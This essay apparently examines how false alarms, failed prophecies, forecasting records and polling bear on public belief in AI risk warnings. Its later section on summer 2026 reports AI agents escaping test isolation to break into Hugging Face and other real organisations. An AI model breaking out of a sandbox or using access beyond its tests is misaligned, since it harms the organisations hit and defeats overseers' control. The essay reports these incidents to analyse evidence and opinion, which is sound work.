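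Many people concluded that Y2K had been a false alarm, though successful repairs would also have led to a quiet January. Suppose a serious bug had a 90 percent chance of causing major disruption if left alone and a 5 percent chance after repairs, while a trivial bug had a 1 percent chance either way. A quiet January would then shift the odds towards "trivial" by a factor of only 1.04 (0.99 / 0.95) among those who made the repairs, compared with 9.9 (0.99 / 0.10) among those who did nothing.

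The best evidence therefore comes from places that hadn't prepared much. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries such as Italy did far less than the United States and also had few serious failures, and he concluded that much of the spending had been unnecessary. The usual reply is that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. Both arguments could be partly right.

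People will have the same argument after any serious effort to make AI safer. If companies hold back a model and no disaster follows, worried people will credit the delay and sceptics will say there was nothing to fear. If every company slowed down, there would be no unprepared group for comparison. Researchers can test a model with its safeguards on and off, which shows whether the safeguards change its behaviour, but not whether a disaster would have happened without them.

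### Crying wolf

Many people who work on warnings worry that false alarms lead the public to ignore later warnings. American tornado warnings are a good way to study this effect, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms and officials keep records of each one.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, analysed four surveys with 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States. They matched people's answers to the record of tornado warnings in their own county over the previous five years. On average, about 87 percent of those warnings were false, and roughly 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every warning was false. Yet participants overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of how often false alarms happened were unrelated to the local record. The record also didn't predict whether they took protective action.

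People who thought false alarms were common were *more* likely to take shelter, and so were people who thought the alerts were accurate. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice the mistakes and also take the warnings seriously.

Other studies do find an effect. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning, so they could report what they had done and not just what they would do. As in the later surveys, a county's real false-alarm rate didn't predict what people believed about it, but it did help predict how they behaved. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio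 (a fairly typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. Deaths are the outcome that matters most, though they are only indirect evidence of whether people took shelter.

Trainor and colleagues, however, cite hurricane research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, among others, which found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people evacuated. Some researchers think people forgive a false alarm if they understand why it happened or regard it as useful practice.

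These results carry over to AI only in part. Even if three out of four tornado warnings are false, it is sensible to keep taking shelter, because it takes half an hour and one warning in four is followed by a tornado somewhere in the area. Pausing AI development would be a much bigger sacrifice, so people can reasonably demand a better record from those who ask for it. But warnings of extinction can't build up such a record, because nobody would be left after the first correct one.

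Tornado warnings also come from one agency with a fixed definition of a false alarm, yet Trainor and colleagues found that the public used the term in many different ways. Some people called a warning false if the storm missed their house, and others counted a change of direction as a near miss. Warnings about AI come from hundreds of people who mean different things by "danger" and "soon", so the public has even more room to disagree about which warnings have failed. The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that residents don't know how often the sirens in their own county have been wrong, since voters probably know just as little about the record of AI forecasters.

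### When a date passes

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that aliens had told her a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe her. No saucers came, and in the early hours of the 21st Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

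*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that members who had avoided publicity before the prophecy failed contacted newspapers afterward. It argued that people who are deeply committed to a belief and surrounded by fellow believers may hold it more firmly and recruit others after it fails. The book became the classic illustration of **cognitive dissonance**, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one has done.

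*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Martin's follower Charles Laughead sent out press releases, there were plans for a book of her teachings, and the researchers' own notes describe a vigorous attempt to win over five visiting teenagers. The book also presents a conversation with strangers in early December as a sign of little recruiting, but a very similar one after the saucers had first failed to appear as a sign of intense recruiting.

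The researchers took an active part in the group, which revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and said his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the light only after that. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the membership.

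The group soon broke up. Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in any of the 24 books of Martin's later teachings. Kelly also notes that researchers who studied other groups after failed predictions, including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses, mostly saw a decline in enthusiasm or recruitment.

Kelly's case about the recruiting is strong, since much of it comes from the researchers' notes. The evidence that everyone gave up the belief is weaker. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife formally took it back, and Laughead told a magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like he reinterpreted the belief than gave it up. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the failure, and that flaws in the study don't undermine cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly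 seems to think. His second point seems right, because the theory rests mostly on later laboratory experiments. But it is no longer safe to cite Martin's followers as proof that a failed prophecy strengthens belief.

Even the original version would tell us little about most people who worry about AI. Martin's group was small, and it expected one event on one day. AI forecasters usually give probabilities spread over many years, and some publish their mistakes, as the *AI 2027* team did. A forecaster who learns from evidence has to move her date, so moving it isn't necessarily making excuses. It is a better sign if she said beforehand what she expected to see, and if her dates sometimes move earlier as well as later.

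*Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a forum post about Kelly's article, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky relied on Festinger's study in his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". He argued that when a prediction fails, the doubters leave first, so the remaining members are more extreme on average even though nobody has become more convinced. That could still be true of some groups, whether they fear AI or dismiss it, but the best-known example no longer supports the idea.

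### AI's own false alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released increasingly large versions until November, when it released the full one and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and critics of AI warnings still bring it up.

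OpenAI's caution might have prevented some misuse, just as the Y2K repairs may have prevented computer failures in 2000. But in August 2019 two computer science graduates from Brown University built and released their own copy of the full model, and no wave of abuse followed. That suggests the alarm about GPT-2 was premature. OpenAI had warned of misuse, not extinction, and the kinds of misuse it listed did become common once better programs existed.

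The open letter of March 2023 is a less clear case. It asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. No company stopped and no catastrophe followed, but the letter hadn't predicted one within six months. Even if the annual risk had been 10 percent, the chance of six months without a catastrophe would have been about 95 percent, so the lack of one barely counts against the letter's warning.

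Sceptics have also given false reassurances. The best record of these comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 people between June and October 2022. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these were about what AI would be able to do, and the table shows the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened.

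| AI result | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

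Both groups expected slower progress, and superforecasters, who had also given much lower probabilities of extinction by AI, were more surprised. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. They clearly aren't independent, because faster-than-expected improvement in language models lies behind all of them. Treated as a single surprise, they give odds of roughly 2.5 to 1 (24.6 / 9.7). That is still a larger shift than three quiet years produced in the earlier example, though that example addressed a different question.

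These were errors about **capability**, meaning what AI can do. A forecaster can make them without being wrong about **harm**, meaning what happens to people as a result, and vice versa. Someone in 2022 might have seen a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2040 and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if it came, which makes 1 percent overall. If the test results persuade her to double the first figure, her total should double to 2 percent. A gold medal in mathematics is not direct evidence about the second figure, but if she has also learned that stronger models are easier to control than she feared, and halves that figure, her total returns to 1 percent.

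In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so there is no sign that good short-term forecasters lean either way on catastrophe. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, because the questions also covered subjects besides AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, for example. Direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air reached 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. That formula does well on most questions, but it would have missed the AI results that surprised everyone.

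### After the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated while OpenAI tested their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's computers. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, but nobody died in any of these incidents.

An incident like this can be much better evidence than a quiet year, because people with different views disagreed about how likely it was. To take invented numbers, suppose a worried person had given a 60 percent chance that AI agents would attack a real company without instructions by the end of 2026, and a sceptic had given 20 percent. The break-in then triples the odds in favour of the worried person's view of how such systems behave. Many sceptics, though, would say they had expected accidents of this kind. The break-in is also weak evidence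 about the several further steps between agents escaping from a test and a catastrophe.

The public's view of AI had already become more negative before these events. The Quinnipiac University Poll has asked three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
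| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

The 11-point jump came before the break-in, and no similar jump followed. The March poll surveyed 1,397 adults. The September poll surveyed 1,202, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. With samples that size, the margin of error on the difference between the polls is nearly five points, so opinion may have worsened by two or three points without showing up in the polls, but a shift as large as the earlier one is very unlikely.

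This doesn't show that the incidents had no effect on fear of catastrophe. Someone who in March expected AI to take her job had no reason to change her answer about daily life because one company's agents had hacked another company. A question about human survival would be a better test, but Quinnipiac asked one in September and not in March. In March, 80 percent said they were at least somewhat concerned about AI in general. In September, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. Because these are different questions, the lower figure in September doesn't show that fear fell.

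Other measures did rise. The share of people who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction grew by ten points between December and August. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39 percent of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent in 2025 but close to the 2023 figure of 40 percent. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 36 to 47 percent, well above its 2023 level of 30 percent. Gallup reports these results by year, but it ran the 2023 and 2024 surveys in the spring. If it kept to that schedule, this rise also came before the break-in. Answers to the survey's questions about jobs and trust in business also became more negative, which suggests that people had plenty of reasons besides rogue agents to think worse of AI.

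In October, 64 percent of Americans said in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC that AI is developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A single poll can't show whether opinion has changed.

### Incidents, warnings and coverage

Even a clear rise in the autumn would be hard to attribute to the incidents. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown came shortly before Politico's mid-September poll, which The Express Tribune describes as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Hinton spoke to reporters the day after the poll ended. Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Comparing one poll from before the summer with one from after it can measure only the combined effect of the break-ins, the insiders'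 warnings, the news coverage and whatever else happened in those months.

These causes also influence each other. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and several colleagues proposed the theory of the **social amplification of risk**. They argued that most people learn about a hazard through others, such as scientists, journalists, officials and campaigners, who select, interpret and pass on facts. Each can make the danger seem larger or smaller than the original event would suggest. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as new laws or a collapse in sales, which people also hear about and react to.

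The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station is a standard example. It killed nobody at the time, but it led to much stricter regulation and did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry. Slovic argued that people took it as a signal that the experts didn't have the technology under control, a conclusion they don't draw from a minor accident with a familiar technology. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened just 12 days earlier, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the alarm was due to the film rather than the accident.

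The Hugging Face break-in fits the theory well. Hardly anyone saw it or suffered from it, so nearly everyone who knows about it heard of it from a company, a journalist or someone with a view on AI. Two months later it was in the news again because Amodei used it as an argument for slowing down. The theory can also explain why people might react too little. If the first reports had called the break-in a routine security fault, the same facts might have passed almost unnoticed.

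But the theory includes no standard for how large a reaction ought to be. The word "amplification" suggests that the public is reacting more strongly than the danger warrants. Nobody knows how strong a reaction AI warrants, so calling the public's reaction exaggerated assumes an answer about how dangerous AI is.

### An hour at Harvard

A warning can draw questions and objections without a new incident, as a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 showed. Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

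Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers they could match, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50 to 70 percent.

The median overstates the change, because with only seven bands to choose from, a few people crossing a boundary can move it by 20 points. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answers, 29 went up and 6 went down. Newcomers moved most, rising by 12 points on average. They also became more confident in their answers, although an hour with one speaker is weak grounds for more confidence.

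The audience had chosen to come, and even before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The matched answers cover only half of the about 180 people who came, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been less likely to fill in a second form.

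Soares was also studying the effect of a talk he gave to promote his own book, and Kestin was studying a conversation he had led. The numbers may still be right, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the study's limits, including that people may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after hearing the case for danger. But a researcher with no stake in the event might have added a second audience that heard a different talk, to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of answering twice. Kestin and Soares report no later survey of the same people, so it is unclear how long the rise lasted.
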